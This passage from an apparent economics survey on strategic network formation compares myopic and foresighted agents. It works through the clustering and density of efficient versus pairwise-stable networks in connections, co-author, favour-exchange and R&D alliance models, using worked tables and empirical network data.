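- Every missing link involves at least one agent worth 10 or 6. It would raise what the other agent gets from her by at most 4, at a cost of 5, so the other agent refuses.

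The next table compares this clique with a hub to the efficient network. The figures are again calculations.

| Measure | Efficient network | Clique with a hub |
|---|---|---|
| Links | 69,972 | 14,694 |
| Density | 0.14 | 0.03 |
| Average local clustering | 0.43 | 0.17 |
| The same average, without agents who have one link | 0.85 | 0.99 |
| Closed-triangle fraction | 0.36 | 0.61 |
| Total payoff | 5,456,254 | 5,434,143 |

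The efficient network is nearly five times as dense as the stable one. Whether it is more clustered depends on the measure, because its average local clustering is much higher but its closed-triangle fraction is much lower.

The efficient network adds 55,278 links to the stable one, all between the core and the agents worth 10. These links create about 4.6 million triangles and raise the local clustering of every agent worth 10 from 0 to 1. But they also give each core member 333 neighbours who aren't linked to each other, which raises the number of open triples by about 9.1 million. Because there are about two new open triples for every new triangle, the closed-triangle fraction falls towards a third.

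Even the result for average local clustering depends on assigning a clustering of 0 to agents with one link. The stable network has 833 such agents and the efficient one has 500. If the average excludes them, the stable network is more clustered on this measure too, at 0.99 against 0.85.

The simulated closed-triangle fractions of 0.20 and 0.08 are a better guide than 0.61 to what myopic agents produce when they meet at random. The network with a fraction of 0.61 would form this way only if hundreds of agents linked to the same hub and to nobody else, and Watts showed that, for identical agents, this becomes ever less likely as the population grows. Patient agents will not necessarily form the efficient network either, because under Theorem 1 they could equally sustain the clique with a hub or either of the networks that the myopic simulations produced.

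The agents disagree about which network is better. The 166 members of the core other than the hub would each get 5,624 in the clique with a hub but only 5,291 in the efficient network, a loss of 6 per cent. Each agent worth 10 would instead gain, getting 5,629 in the efficient network compared with 5,397 in the clique with a hub. The hub and the agents worth 6 do equally well in both. The core's 55,278 extra links in the efficient network therefore raise the total payoff by only 0.4 per cent, and only the agents worth 10 benefit.

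Song and van der Schaar show that no group would gain by leaving an efficient network to form one of its own, provided that the most valuable agents don't have negative payoffs. No agent in this population has a negative payoff. But their result assumes that a group that leaves gives up all its links to outsiders. The core agents would rather keep the hub, who connects them to everyone, and drop only the agents worth 10, but the threat of collective punishment stops them.

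### How much depends on the link cost

An agent worth 16 and an agent worth 10 should link only if the cost is below 5.2, and the simulations set it at 5. These calculations for the same 1,000 agents show that a slightly higher cost would have removed the 55,278 links by which the two networks in the last table differ.

| Link cost | Links in the efficient network | Density | Average local clustering | Closed-triangle fraction |
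|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 to 4.4 | 152,972 | 0.31 | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| 4.4 to 5.2 | 69,972 | 0.14 | 0.43 | 0.36 |
| 5.2 to 6.4 | 14,694 | 0.03 | 0.17 | 0.61 |
| 6.4 to about 2,700 | 999 | 0.002 | 0 | 0 |

At a cost of 5.3, the clique with a hub is the efficient network and is also pairwise stable. The average local clustering in the foresighted column would then be 0.17, below the 0.20 that the myopic agents reached at a cost of 5. At a cost of 4.2, it would be 0.88, well above that of either real network. So the value of 0.43 depends on where the cost happens to lie among these thresholds at least as much as on foresight.

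In the first three rows, the two measures of clustering also move in opposite directions. As the link cost falls, the efficient network gains both triangles and open triples, but over this range it gains open triples faster.

Foresight still matters below 5.2. At 4.2 or 5, a myopic agent worth 16 would refuse or cut most of the links she would have in the efficient network, while a patient one might keep them. The comparison can't establish the size of the effect, because Song and van der Schaar assumed the values and costs in their simulations rather than estimating them from the Facebook or physics data.

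### How dense the real networks are

SNAP gives the number of links and triangles in both datasets. The next table shows these counts alongside those for the two calculated networks. It also includes the average number of links per agent, because density tends to be lower in larger networks.

| Network | Links | Links per agent | Density | Triangles divided by agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook users | 88,234 | 44 | 0.011 | 399 |
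| Physics co-authors | 118,521 | 20 | 0.002 | 280 |
| Efficient network | 69,972 | 140 | 0.14 | 5,378 |
| Clique with a hub | 14,694 | 29 | 0.03 | 762 |

The pairwise stable network is closer to the real ones on all of these measures except the raw number of links. The efficient network is about 13 times as dense as the Facebook data and 85 times as dense as the physics data. Its density stays about the same in larger populations with the same mix of types, so its smaller size doesn't explain the gap. With 4,039 agents, it would have about 1.13 million links, and the average user would have 562 friends instead of 44.

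If foresight makes networks denser, it moves the model's predicted density further from these data. The foresighted model fits better only on clustering, and how the data were gathered matters for that comparison.

SNAP built the Facebook network by merging the friendship circles of ten users, linking each of the ten to everyone in their own circle. Someone with four links inside one circle, including one to the person at its centre, has a local clustering of at least 0.5, because the central person knows the other three. For someone with 44 such links, the minimum is only 0.05. But the data also leave out friends outside the ten circles, who are the least likely to know the rest.

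Network Repository's *fb wosn friends*, a larger sample with about 63,700 Facebook users and 1.3 million links, gives a very different result. Its average local clustering is 0.21, almost the same as the 0.20 of the myopic simulation with three types and only half the foresighted 0.43. Its closed-triangle fraction is 0.15, or about 0.06 if the site counts each triangle three times, compared with 0.08 in the myopic simulation and 0.36 in the efficient network. Which model looks more realistic therefore depends on the Facebook sample used, though this doesn't show that Facebook users are myopic, since nobody fitted the simulation to them.

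The physics network has a simpler source of clustering. SNAP's *High Energy Physics* dataset links every pair of researchers who wrote a paper together between January 1993 and April 2003, so a paper with 20 authors creates a clique with 190 links, even if no pair weighed up whether to link. About 7 per cent of the researchers are outside the largest connected group, whereas all three model networks connect everyone.

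The efficient network also differs from real social networks in its assortativity, the correlation between the numbers of links at the two ends of each link. Song and van der Schaar list positive assortativity, which means that people with many links tend to be linked to others with many links, among the main findings of empirical work. Network Repository gives a value of 0.16 for the larger Facebook sample. The value for the efficient network is −0.66, because most links join a member of the core, who has 499 links, to an agent worth 10, who has 167. The clique with a hub also has a negative value, −0.35, but it is closer to the Facebook figure.

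## Clustering that does not depend on anticipating new links

The high clustering of Facebook users and physicists would support the foresighted model only if myopic agents could not produce it. Myopic agents produced little clustering in Song and van der Schaar's simulations, but there each link reduced an agent's payoff by the same amount, agents met at random, and they gained no particular benefit from having a friend in common. If any one of these assumptions is changed, heavily clustered networks can form without agents anticipating new links.

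### Cheap links within a group

Jackson and Rogers (2004), in *The Economics of Small Worlds*, change one feature of the connections model, the cost of a link. Agents live on K islands, with J agents on each. An island can represent a place, a research field or a political outlook. A link costs each of the two agents it connects c if they share an island and a higher amount, C, if they don't. As in Jackson and Wolinsky's truncated version, an agent gets a benefit of δ^d from someone at distance d, or nothing if d exceeds a limit D.

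Two conditions on costs determine the main features of every pairwise stable network:

- c < δ − δ². Two people on the same island gain from a direct link even if they already have a friend in common, so each island becomes a clique.
- C < δ + (J − 1)δ². A link to an island that is otherwise out of reach pays for itself, because it brings one direct contact and J − 1 more people at distance two.

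The diameter is then at most D + 1. If C is also above δ − δ³, clustering is at least (J − 1)(J − 2)/(J²K²), whether one averages over agents or counts triples. The bound is loose, but it stays near 1/K² as large islands grow.

For two islands of five people, with δ = 0.5, c = 0.2, C = 1 and D = 3, the bound guarantees clustering of at least 0.12, but the stable network has far more.

| Network | Links | Density | Average local clustering | Closed-triangle fraction | Total payoff | Pairwise stable? |
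|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two separate cliques | 20 | 0.44 | 1 | 1 | 12 | No |
| Two cliques, one bridge | 21 | 0.47 | 0.92 | 0.71 | 19 | Yes |
| Two cliques, two bridges between different people | 22 | 0.49 | 0.84 | 0.56 | 19.25 | No |

Myopic agents who keep meeting at random are certain to end up with one bridge. A link within an island is worth at least 0.25 to each agent it joins and costs each 0.2, whatever other links exist, so all of these links form and last. The first bridge between two fully linked islands gives each agent it joins 0.5 + 4 × 0.25 = 1.5, at a cost of 1. A second bridge would give each at most 0.75, which is less than the cost, so they refuse it. Foresight is not needed here because no agent has to accept a loss along the way, unlike in the case of the five identical agents who built a circle.

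Foresight could still change this network, but it would make it less clustered. The second bridge lowers the net payoff of the two agents it links by 0.25 each and raises that of six others by 0.125 each, so the efficient network includes it. Patient agents with a public signal could sustain it. Density would rise slightly, and average local clustering would fall from 0.92 to 0.84, because a link between two cliques closes no triangle.

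The result depends on a low cost c for links within islands. Once c exceeds δ − δ², stable networks may contain no triangles, just as with identical agents. The result also depends on benefits decaying with distance. Jackson and Rogers cite work by Andrea Galeotti, Sanjeev Goyal and Jurjen Kamphorst in which benefits hardly fall with distance, and stable networks have only the links needed to stay connected, so there is no clustering. Jackson and Rogers also acknowledge that their own networks are far too regular to be realistic.

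### Introductions and limited knowledge

The islands model fixes in advance which links cost less. In *Making Friends Meet* (Siedlarek 2020), this depends on the existing network. Two people can form a link on their own, or a shared contact can introduce them, which costs less but requires her agreement. She may be reluctant if she is their only connection, because she takes a share of what they gain from each other and loses it once they deal directly.

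Suppose that Kim is the only contact of both Ida and Jo. Ida and Jo produce 0.5 by dealing through Kim, who keeps 0.1 of it. A direct link would produce 0.8 after upkeep, so they would gain 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4 between them. Finding each other unaided costs 0.5, so they don't do it. If Kim's introduction cuts that cost to 0.2, they gain 0.2 and can pay her the 0.1 that she loses, leaving 0.1 for the three to share. The three then form a triangle. If Kim kept 0.3 instead of 0.1, Ida and Jo would gain 0.6 from a direct link, which is more than the 0.5 cost, so they would form one without her introduction.

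Siedlarek extends pairwise stability from two agents to three but still assumes that agents are myopic. Kim's lost share is an immediate effect of the new link, and nobody considers what others will do next. Stable networks in this model have a minimum level of clustering that depends on the go-between's share and on the discount for introductions. Siedlarek also cites evidence that people do meet through existing contacts. Adalbert Mayer and Steven Puller found that having a friend in common strongly predicted a new link in university social networks, and Brian Uzzi found that firms in New York's apparel industry often met new partners through existing ones.

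People may also link to friends of friends because they don't know about anyone else, as König assumes in *The formation of networks with local spillovers and limited observability* (2016). Newcomers arrive one at a time. Each picks a few people at random, sees them and the people they have linked to, and forms several links within this sample. She prefers those who already have many links, but chance also affects her choice. König states that she chooses myopically. The people already present make no decisions.

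A newcomer who links to one person and to one of that person's contacts closes a triangle. If newcomers see only a small part of the network and choose more or less at random within it, clustering persists however large the network becomes. If they can see everyone, it falls towards zero. König fitted the model to three networks:

| Network | People | Links per person | Average local clustering | People each newcomer looks up (estimate) |
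|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inventors of drugs | 27,492 | 3.5 | 0.64 | 1 |
| Condensed-matter physicists | 23,133 | 8.1 | 0.63 | 1 |
| Economists | 24,721 | 5.8 | 0.23 | 2 |

The model closely reproduces how clustering varies with the number of links a person has. It also reproduces the tendency of well-connected people to link to one another, whereas the efficient network in Song and van der Schaar's comparison shows the opposite tendency. But the model does not account for the cliques that form automatically when several people work on the same paper or patent, so the estimates leave some doubt about what mechanism produces the clustering.

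Clustering here does not require chance. If newcomers always choose the most popular people they can see, they all link to the same few. With 1,000 people and four links per newcomer, the network's density is 0.008. Its average local clustering is above 0.99 because each newcomer's four contacts are all linked to one another. The closed-triangle fraction is only 0.003 because the four hubs have hundreds of neighbours who are not linked to one another.

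### What myopic models can recover from data

König's newcomers never reconsider their links. Mele (2017), in *A Structural Model of Dense Network Formation*, allows continual revision. Agents meet in random order, and each decides whether to have a one-way link to the person she meets, given the current network and a random fluctuation in her tastes. In Mele's notation, a link from i to j changes i's payoff by

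u_ij + m_ij (if j links to i) + the sum of v_ik over everyone j links to + the sum of v_kj over everyone who links to i

The first term is the direct value of the link and the second is a bonus if it is mutual. The last two cover indirect connections, one for the people i can now reach through j and the other for the people who can now reach j through i.

These payoffs have a convenient property. A single score, Q, exists for every network such that whenever an agent changes a link, Q changes by exactly as much as her own payoff, leaving aside the fluctuation in tastes. Game theorists call this a potential game. In the long run, the probability of finding the agents in network g is

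exp(Q(g)) / (sum of exp(Q) over all possible networks)

A network that scores 1 point higher than another therefore appears about 2.7 times as often. This is an exponential random graph, a standard statistical model in which a network's probability depends on how many links, mutual pairs and other patterns it contains. Statisticians used such models long before anyone showed that myopic choice could produce them.

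The networks are dense, meaning that the number of links grows in proportion to the number of pairs, so myopia does not prevent density. But Mele proved that if none of the externalities is negative, a large network from this model looks the same as one in which every link forms independently with the same probability. There is then no extra clustering, because any two of a person's neighbours are no more likely to be linked than any two strangers. Estimation can separate the externalities from the direct value of links only if at least one externality is negative and large enough.

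Related models obtain clustering by adding something to these payoffs. In *A Structural Model of Homophily and Clustering in Social Networks*, agents belong to communities, much like Jackson and Rogers's islands, and pairs who meet maximize their combined current payoff. The agents in *The Strength of Local Structures in Decentralized Network Formation* value small patterns of links directly, and the network can change abruptly when incentives change only slightly, so density can jump without a change in foresight. Menzel (2015), in *Strategic Network Formation with Many Agents*, assumes that the observed network is pairwise stable and allows for a preference for linking to people with whom one already shares a neighbour.

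All these methods assume that agents are myopic and then estimate their payoffs. A good fit shows that foresight isn't needed to explain the data, but it doesn't show that the people in the data are myopic. Foresighted agents with no preference for shared neighbours might form the same network as myopic agents who have that preference.

### Favours and friends in common

The favour-exchange model of Jackson and colleagues requires agents to look ahead to the loss of links they already have. Suppose that in each period, each of two neighbours has a 5 per cent chance of needing a favour from the other. A favour raises the receiver's payoff by 10 and lowers the giver's by 4. Each neighbour therefore gains 0.05 × (10 − 4) = 0.3 per period on average. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, all future periods together are worth 0.3 × 0.9/0.1 = 2.7 to each.

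A neighbour who would lose 4 by doing a favour now refuses if she would otherwise lose only one relationship, worth 2.7 to her. If refusing would end two such relationships, she would lose 5.4, so she helps. The number of relationships that must be at stake depends on her patience.

| Discount factor γ | Future value of one relationship | Relationships that must be at stake | Smallest clique that sustains favours |
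|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 1.2 | 4 | 5 people |
| 0.85 | 1.7 | 3 | 4 people |
| 0.90 | 2.7 | 2 | 3 people |
| 0.95 | 5.7 | 1 | 2 people |

In this model, myopic agents never do favours, so they have no links based on them. Agents with some foresight need cliques to sustain favours, but above a γ of about 0.93, two agents can sustain them without any clustering. More patience reduces the clustering that agents need, although they may still have more than that.

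At γ = 0.9, a triangle can sustain the exchange of favours without anyone deliberately punishing a refusal. Suppose that A, B and C exchange favours and A refuses to help B. The relationship between A and B ends, which leaves B with only C. One relationship isn't enough to make B help, so C can no longer count on her, and that relationship ends too. C now has only A, and their relationship ends for the same reason. A has lost both of her links by refusing one favour. The three also can't agree to keep the remaining links, because nobody with a single link would keep her promises.

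A circle of four also gives everyone two relationships, but it has no triangles, and if A refuses B, the loss spreads round the circle to C, who has no link to A. Jackson and colleagues require the damage to stay local, which rules the circle out. When everyone is alike, this leaves "social quilts", networks of cliques that join at single people without forming larger loops. If A belongs to two triangles and lets down a friend in one, the other survives.

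In Çelebi's *Substitutability in Favor Exchange* (2023), one helper can replace another, so each additional relationship is worth less than the last. Pairs can then sustain intermediate levels of cooperation without shared contacts.

Ordinary measures of clustering can be low even where every relationship needs a shared friend. Jackson and colleagues call a link supported if its two ends have a friend in common. *A Typology of Social Capital and Associated Network Measures* (Jackson 2017) gives an example in which every link is supported but clustering is only 1/15. A person whose 16 friends form eight linked pairs has this local clustering. Each friend shares another friend with her, but only 8 of the 120 pairs of her friends know each other.

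### Evidence from Indian villages

The main evidence comes from 75 villages in the Indian state of Karnataka. *A Network Formation Model Based on Subgraphs* (2016) treats households as the agents and separates links for exchanging favours from links for exchanging advice. In its statistical model, triangles and single links form separately, and a triangle requires three households to agree while a single link requires two. If favours need a shared contact, then supported links (links between households that share a contact) should be more common in the favour network than in the advice network. The difference in support between the two networks is statistically significant (p = 0.0146).

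Comparing two networks among the same households is more informative than measuring clustering in one, because neighbourhood and family affect both networks. *The Local Approach to Causal Inference under Network Interference* (2021) describes another way to distinguish the theory from competing ones. Favours should depend on whether a third person can monitor the exchange, and not on clustering once support is held constant. Jackson and colleagues took favour networks with high support and low clustering as evidence for their model.

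But these villages also resemble islands. *Deep description of static and dynamic network ties in Honduran villages* (2026) cites an analysis by Montes and colleagues that combined 12 kinds of relationship in the 75 Karnataka villages and found clustering of about 0.6. People were more likely to have ties within their own caste, significantly so in 98 per cent of the villages, with odds ratios from about 1.1 to 18.6. Links within a caste that take little effort or have social approval could account for much of that clustering. They could also account for the gap between favours and advice if people ask for advice across caste lines more readily than they ask for rice or money.

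*Social Networks as Contract Enforcement*, an experiment in 34 Indian villages, avoids part of this problem by randomly assigning both partners and outside enforcement of their agreements. Socially close pairs cooperated even without enforcement, while distant pairs did not. This fits the idea that networks can replace courts, but close friends may also cooperate out of affection, and the experiment compared pairs by social distance rather than by whether they had friends in common.

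### Observations that could separate the mechanisms

A single snapshot of a network is compatible with all of these accounts. The accounts differ more in their predictions of where new links appear and what happens when someone leaves.

| Source of clustering | Where new links appear | A link whose ends lose their only shared contact |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap links within groups | Within groups, with or without a shared contact | Lasts |
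| Introductions or local search | Between people with a shared contact, even across groups | Lasts, because its set-up cost is already spent |
| Enforcement of favours | Where they complete a clique | Ends, unless the pair is patient enough to manage alone |
| Anticipation of new links | Also where an agent loses at first | Depends on which links the two expect next |

To test for the effect of groups, one could compare pairs from the same caste who do and don't share a contact. If the shared contact makes no difference to whether they link, the ease of linking within the group is enough to explain the triangles. Departures for reasons unrelated to the network, such as a death or a job elsewhere, would be a good test of enforcement. The arrival of a new court or lender would be another, because it should weaken the need for shared contacts in favour networks but leave advice networks much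 as they were.

Such tests require data on how links form and end. The Honduran study covers how health, friendship, financial and hostile ties form and last among 20,232 people in 176 villages. Even data like these rarely include payoffs. The clearest sign of foresight about new links is an agent who accepts a link at a loss and recovers that loss only when others link in turn. Without knowing what the first link was worth to her, an observer can't distinguish that agent from a myopic one who liked the person she met.

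## When foresight predicts fewer links

An agent who looks ahead will accept a link at a loss only if she expects the links that others then form to help her. Other people's links never do any harm in the connections model, but they do in Jackson and Wolinsky's co-author model, so there an agent who looks ahead has reason to refuse links that a myopic agent would accept.

Each researcher in this model divides her time equally among her projects. If i has n_i projects and her co-author j has n_j, their joint project gives each of them

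1/n_i + 1/n_j + 1/(n_i × n_j)

The first two terms are the time i and j put in. The third is a bonus for working closely together, which shrinks when either takes on other work. Links have no direct cost.

Suppose A works only with B, and C only with D. Everyone gets 1 + 1 + 1 = 3. If B and C start a project together, each gets 1.25 from it and 2 from their old one, for a total of 3.25. The table shows what happens as the four researchers keep adding links.

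| Link added | A | B | C | D | Total | Density | Average local clustering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (two pairs) | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 12 | 0.33 | 0 |
| B–C | 2 | 3.25 | 3.25 | 2 | 10.5 | 0.50 | 0 |
| A–D | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 10 | 0.67 | 0 |
| A–C | 2.78 | 2 | 2.78 | 2 | 9.56 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| B–D | 2.33 | 2.33 | 2.33 | 2.33 | 9.33 | 1 | 1 |

Each new link benefits the two researchers when they form it, yet all four researchers end up with less than they had at the start. Myopic researchers can't avoid this, because the complete network is the only pairwise stable network for four people.

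### Why co-authors take on too many projects

Jackson and Wolinsky's Proposition 4 covers any number of researchers. According to its first part, separate pairs are efficient when that number is even. As long as everyone has a project, the time terms add up to an average of 2 per researcher, however they divide their time, so only the bonus varies. The bonus averages at most 1 per researcher, and reaches 1 only if everyone has a single co-author. In a complete network of N researchers, each gets 2 + 1/(N − 1), so the bonus nearly disappears when N is large.

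The second part describes the stable networks. Researcher i gains from a link to j exactly when

(n_i + 2)/(n_j + 1) > the average of 1/n_k over i's present co-authors k

The right-hand side is never above 1, so i wants to work with anyone who has no more projects than she has. Jackson and Wolinsky deduce that a stable network consists of separate cliques, no two of the same size. For the network to be stable, members of a smaller clique must find members of a larger one too busy to be worth a link, so the larger clique must be much bigger. Their proposition requires its size to exceed the square of the smaller clique's size, but the inequality also allows exactly the square, so a pair beside a clique of four is stable.

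With 22 researchers, a network of three separate cliques of 2, 4 and 16 would be stable. Its density would be 0.55 and its average local clustering 0.91. The efficient network of 11 pairs has a density of 0.05 and no clustering.

The inequality also explains why one link leads to another. When B takes on a second project, A has less close collaboration to lose, so the right-hand side falls for A. Her gain from linking to D is 0.25 while everyone is in pairs and 0.5 after B and C have linked. B considers the bonus she loses on her project with A, but not A's loss.

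A foresighted B weighs a temporary payoff of 3.25 against the permanent payoff of 2.33 that follows. Suppose that one random pair meets each period, that everyone stays in pairs if B refuses to link with C, and that otherwise any two people who gain immediately will link. B then refuses if her discount factor is above about 0.62.

The three ways to pair four researchers also form a farsightedly stable set, because nobody strictly prefers one pairing to another, and in every other network someone with less than 3 can start a farsighted improving path that ends in pairs. There may be other farsightedly stable sets. Herings and colleagues' theorem about a network that is best for everyone doesn't apply here, since the hub of a four-person star would get 5, more than in a pair.

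However, B gains from refusing only if the others refuse too. If A is about to link to D, B loses her close collaboration with A whatever she does. With four researchers, any two who are not linked would both benefit from linking, whatever the rest of the network looks like. Dutta and colleagues proved that under this condition some equilibrium leads to the complete network, however patient the agents are, so foresight makes the sparse outcome possible here but does not guarantee it.

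### Looking two or three steps ahead

In *How Farsightedness Affects Network Formation*, Morbitzer, Buskens and colleagues (2014) asked how far ahead researchers would have to look to avoid forming the complete network. In their model, a researcher who looks two steps ahead assumes that the others are myopic, and one who looks three steps ahead assumes that the others look two. Each researcher compares her present payoff with her payoffs in the networks that might follow, ignoring any payoffs along the way.

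A foresighted player doesn't know which pair will meet next, so she also needs a rule for dealing with that uncertainty. Morbitzer and colleagues tried three rules, in which she considers the best case, the worst case or the average. If B links to C in the four-person example, the next link will leave B with a payoff of 2.5, 2.25 or 3.67, which average 2.81. B refuses the link under the average and worst-case rules but accepts it under the best-case rule because she could end up with 3.67.

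The simulations covered groups of three to eight researchers, starting five times from each of the 13,595 possible network shapes. The program picked pairs at random and let them change their link if they wanted to, until no pair wanted to change. The table gives the percentage of runs that ended in the complete network.

| Foresight and rule | 3 people | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
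| Myopic | 100 | 100 | 100 | 99 | 99 | 99 |
| Two steps, average | 50 | 51 | 89 | 93 | 98 | 98 |
| Three steps, average | 50 | 16 | 27 | 32 | 97 | 97 |
| Two steps, worst case | 50 | 49 | 55 | 64 | 75 | 83 |
| Three steps, worst case | 50 | 31 | 27 | 16 | 9 | 22 |

Under the average rule, the largest group that often avoids the complete network has four people when they look two steps ahead and six when they look three steps ahead. Under the best-case rule, groups of five or more nearly always end up in the complete network, because someone can always imagine a better position.

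Under the average rule, looking two steps ahead is not enough in larger groups, because most of the harm comes after the second step. With six researchers in three pairs, 11 different links could follow the one between B and C. Only four of them would leave B with less than 3. The other seven include further projects of her own and links involving people she doesn't work with. Her average payoff across all 11 is 3.02, so she accepts the link with C. With eight researchers, the average is 3.09.

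When seven researchers looked three steps ahead under the worst-case rule, only 9 per cent of runs ended in the complete network, but only about 1 per cent ended in the efficient one. Researchers following this rule mostly stop early, after fewer than four link changes on average in this case, so the final network depends heavily on the starting one. With eight researchers, 981 network shapes are stable under the rule, compared with two when researchers are myopic. The percentages would change if the simulations gave more weight to some starting networks, such as those with few links.

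Fewer links can also mean a lower total payoff. With three researchers, half of the foresighted runs ended with one pair and an isolated third researcher, for a total of 6, compared with 7.5 in the complete network. The pair refuse the third researcher because, as before, they would each end up with less.

Aumann and Myerson's *Endogenous Formation of Links Between Players and of Coalitions* (2003), first published in 1988, has an older example of the same pattern. Any two of three players can produce 60 together, and all three can produce 72. Connected players split what they produce according to the Shapley value, which gives each player her average contribution over all the orders in which they could join. With one link, the two linked players get 30 each. With two links, the middle player gets 44 and the others 14 each, and with three links everyone gets 24.

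Myopic players form all three links, but foresighted players can stop at one, because each member of the first pair knows that the 44 she would get by adding a second link would soon fall to 24. With one link, density is 0.33 instead of 1, clustering is 0 instead of 1, and the players produce a total of 60 instead of 72.

### Research alliances that firms form in order to exclude others

Rival firms that share research face a similar problem, but in their case foresight changes who is connected and leaves the number of links alone. Mauleon, Sempere-Monerris and Vannetelbosch (2023), in *R&D network formation with myopic and farsighted firms*, assume that an alliance lowers the costs of every firm connected to it, directly or indirectly. The firms then compete in the same market. With n firms, each firm's payoff, a figure that rises with its profit, is

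a constant + (n + 1) × (size of its own group) − (sum of the squared sizes of all groups)

If a group of s firms joins a group of t, each of the s firms gains t × (n + 1 − 2s), and every firm outside the two groups loses 2st. A firm therefore wants its group to merge with another only if its own group contains at most half the firms in the industry. Above that size, the merger helps its new partners more than the firm itself.

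The next table gives payoffs for eight firms when the constant is 42.

| Group sizes | Payoff in each group |
|---|---|
| 8 | 50 |
| 7 and 1 | 55 and 1 |
| 6 and 2 | 56 and 20 |
| 6, 1 and 1 | 58, 13 and 13 |
| 5 and 3 | 53 and 35 |
| 5, 2 and 1 | 57, 30 and 21 |

Myopic firms end up in groups of five and three. If all the firms are foresighted, groups of six and two are stable. In larger industries, the two groups split the firms about half and half if they are myopic, and three quarters to one quarter if they are foresighted.

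To move from groups of five and three to groups of six and two, a foresighted firm in the larger group first links to one in the smaller group, although this lowers its own payoff from 53 to 50. The connected firms then drop two members, and the six that remain get 55 after the first is dropped and 58 after the second. When the two excluded firms link to each other, the six end up with 56. The firm from the smaller group agrees to the first link because it expects to be one of the six.

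Foresight also makes firms keep alliances that they would otherwise end. A myopic firm in the group of six could raise its payoff from 56 to 57 by cutting off one more member. A foresighted firm expects the excluded firm to join the group of two, which would leave the remaining five with 53 each.

Both outcomes have six links, with a density of 0.21 and no clustering. Mauleon and colleagues assume that knowledge travels through the network without loss and that a redundant link has a tiny cost, so no firm wants to close a triangle. In this example, the total of profits and consumer surplus is about 5 per cent higher with groups of six and two than with groups of five and three. A single group of eight, with seven links, would raise the total by 16 per cent.

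The foresighted outcome also depends on looking far enough ahead. *Limited Farsightedness in R&D Network Formation* (2023), by the same researchers, finds that the near-equal groups survive any limited horizon of two or more steps, while the three-quarters group does not.

### How far the sign of the externality predicts the change

The usual intuition, as stated in *Networks* (2016), is that people form too few links when links benefit third parties and too many when links harm them, because they don't fully account for the effect on others. Buechel and Hellmann (2012), in *Under-connected and over-connected networks*, asked when this is true. They call a network over-connected if removing some links, without adding any, would raise welfare, and under-connected if adding some links, without removing any, would raise it.

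Buechel and Hellmann prove (Theorem 1) that with positive externalities, a network is not over-connected if no agent in it can gain by cutting any set of her own links. Removing an agent's own links then doesn't help her, and removing links between others can't help her either, so nobody gains from a smaller network. To extend the result to pairwise stability, which considers cuts only one link at a time, they add the condition that an agent's other links never raise the value of a link to her. The connections model satisfies this condition.

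A network can have more links than the efficient one and still be under-connected. Jackson and Wolinsky called their 16-agent tetrahedron over-connected because it has three more links than the efficient star. But the star isn't part of the tetrahedron, so removing links alone can't produce it. Buechel and Hellmann show that the tetrahedron is in fact under-connected. With δ = 0.9 and c = 1, adding one particular missing link would raise the total payoff by about 1.3, but the two agents who would have to form it would lose 0.17 each.

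The result for negative externalities is weaker. Theorem 2 rules out under-connected networks only if the two agents forming a link can pay each other, the same condition on the value of further links holds, and welfare is the sum of payoffs. Without payments, an agent may refuse a link that would greatly benefit the other, as Q refused R, and the network may lack worthwhile links even though links harm third parties. In the co-author model, every pairwise stable network is over-connected even without payments.

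Sanjeev Goyal and Sumit Joshi's model of a patent race meets the conditions of Theorem 2. Each alliance speeds up the research of the two firms that form it, which lowers their rivals' chances of being first. In Buechel and Hellmann's version, a firm with d alliances gets d/(ρ + D) − dc, where D is the sum of all firms' alliance counts, ρ is a discount rate and c is the cost of an alliance. With ρ = 1 and c = 0.055, four firms in two pairs get 0.145 each. Two firms from different pairs can raise their payoffs to 0.176 by linking, but the other two then link as well, leaving all four in a circle with 0.112 each.

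Firms that foresee this can stay in pairs, which halves the density from 0.67 to 0.33 and leaves clustering at zero. But three firms would each get 0.176 in a triangle without the fourth, so foresight doesn't single out the pairs here.

These theorems concern what would be good for the group, but a foresighted agent accepts a link if its immediate effect on her own payoff plus the effect of everything that follows is positive. For B in the co-author example, the immediate effect is +0.25 and later links take away 0.92. For the first two agents in the five-agent circle with a link cost of 0.55, the immediate effect is −0.05 and later links add 0.45.

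The sign of the later effect depends on whether other people's links help or hurt her and on whether her own link leads others to form more or fewer links.

| | Her link leads others to form more links | Her link leads others to form fewer links |
|---|---|---|
| Others' links help her | Foresight favours linking (five-agent circle) | Foresight favours holding back (agents who leave a circle to become outer agents in a star) |
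| Others' links hurt her | Foresight favours holding back (co-authors) | Foresight favours linking (firms that keep an ally from joining their rivals) |

The sign of the externality alone predicts whether foresight adds or removes links only when links encourage further links, and the prediction reverses when one link replaces another. If some later links help an agent and others hurt her, the prediction also depends on the sizes of these effects and the order in which agents meet.

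Clustering need not change with density in any of these cases, because it depends on whether the links added or removed close triangles. The last table summarizes the main cases. Unless otherwise noted, it shows changes from the networks that myopic agents form to those that foresight can support.

| Externality | Link cost | Agents | Effect on density | Effect on clustering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
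| Positive | Below δ − δ² | Alike | None | None |
| Positive | Between δ − δ² and δ | Alike | None or lower, if a star forms | None or lower |
| Positive | Somewhat above δ | Alike | Higher in the small examples | None, stays at zero |
| Positive | Between (1 − δ) × the lower value and (1 − δ) × the average value | Unequal in value | Higher, if agents can punish refusals | Higher local average, but the closed-triangle fraction may fall |
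| Positive | Low within groups, high between them | Alike apart from their group | Slightly higher, if agents can punish refusals | Lower |
| Negative (co-authors) | No direct cost | Alike | Lower in small groups, little change in larger ones if foresight is short | Lower in small groups |
| Negative (patent race, starting in pairs) | Moderate | Alike | Lower | None, stays at zero |
| Mixed (research alliances) | Negligible | Alike | None | None, stays at zero |

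## Limited foresight and populations that mix myopic and foresighted agents

A model can limit how many steps ahead agents look, as Morbitzer and colleagues did in their simulations, or give foresight to only some agents. The predicted network doesn't always fall between those for entirely myopic and fully foresighted agents.

### Looking K steps ahead

Herings, Mauleon and Vannetelbosch (2014), in *Stability of Networks under Limited Farsightedness*, define stability for agents who foresee at most K link changes, including their own. The version published in 2019 calls this horizon-K farsightedness. A stable set has to meet the same three conditions as a pairwise farsightedly stable set, with the first two adapted to the horizon:

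- Deterrence: an agent who considers a link change that leads out of the set counts a network as a possible end point if it lies exactly at the limit of her horizon, because she can't see what would follow. A network closer than that counts only if it belongs to the set.
- External stability: agents outside the set can reach it by following one or more farsighted improving paths of at most K steps each.

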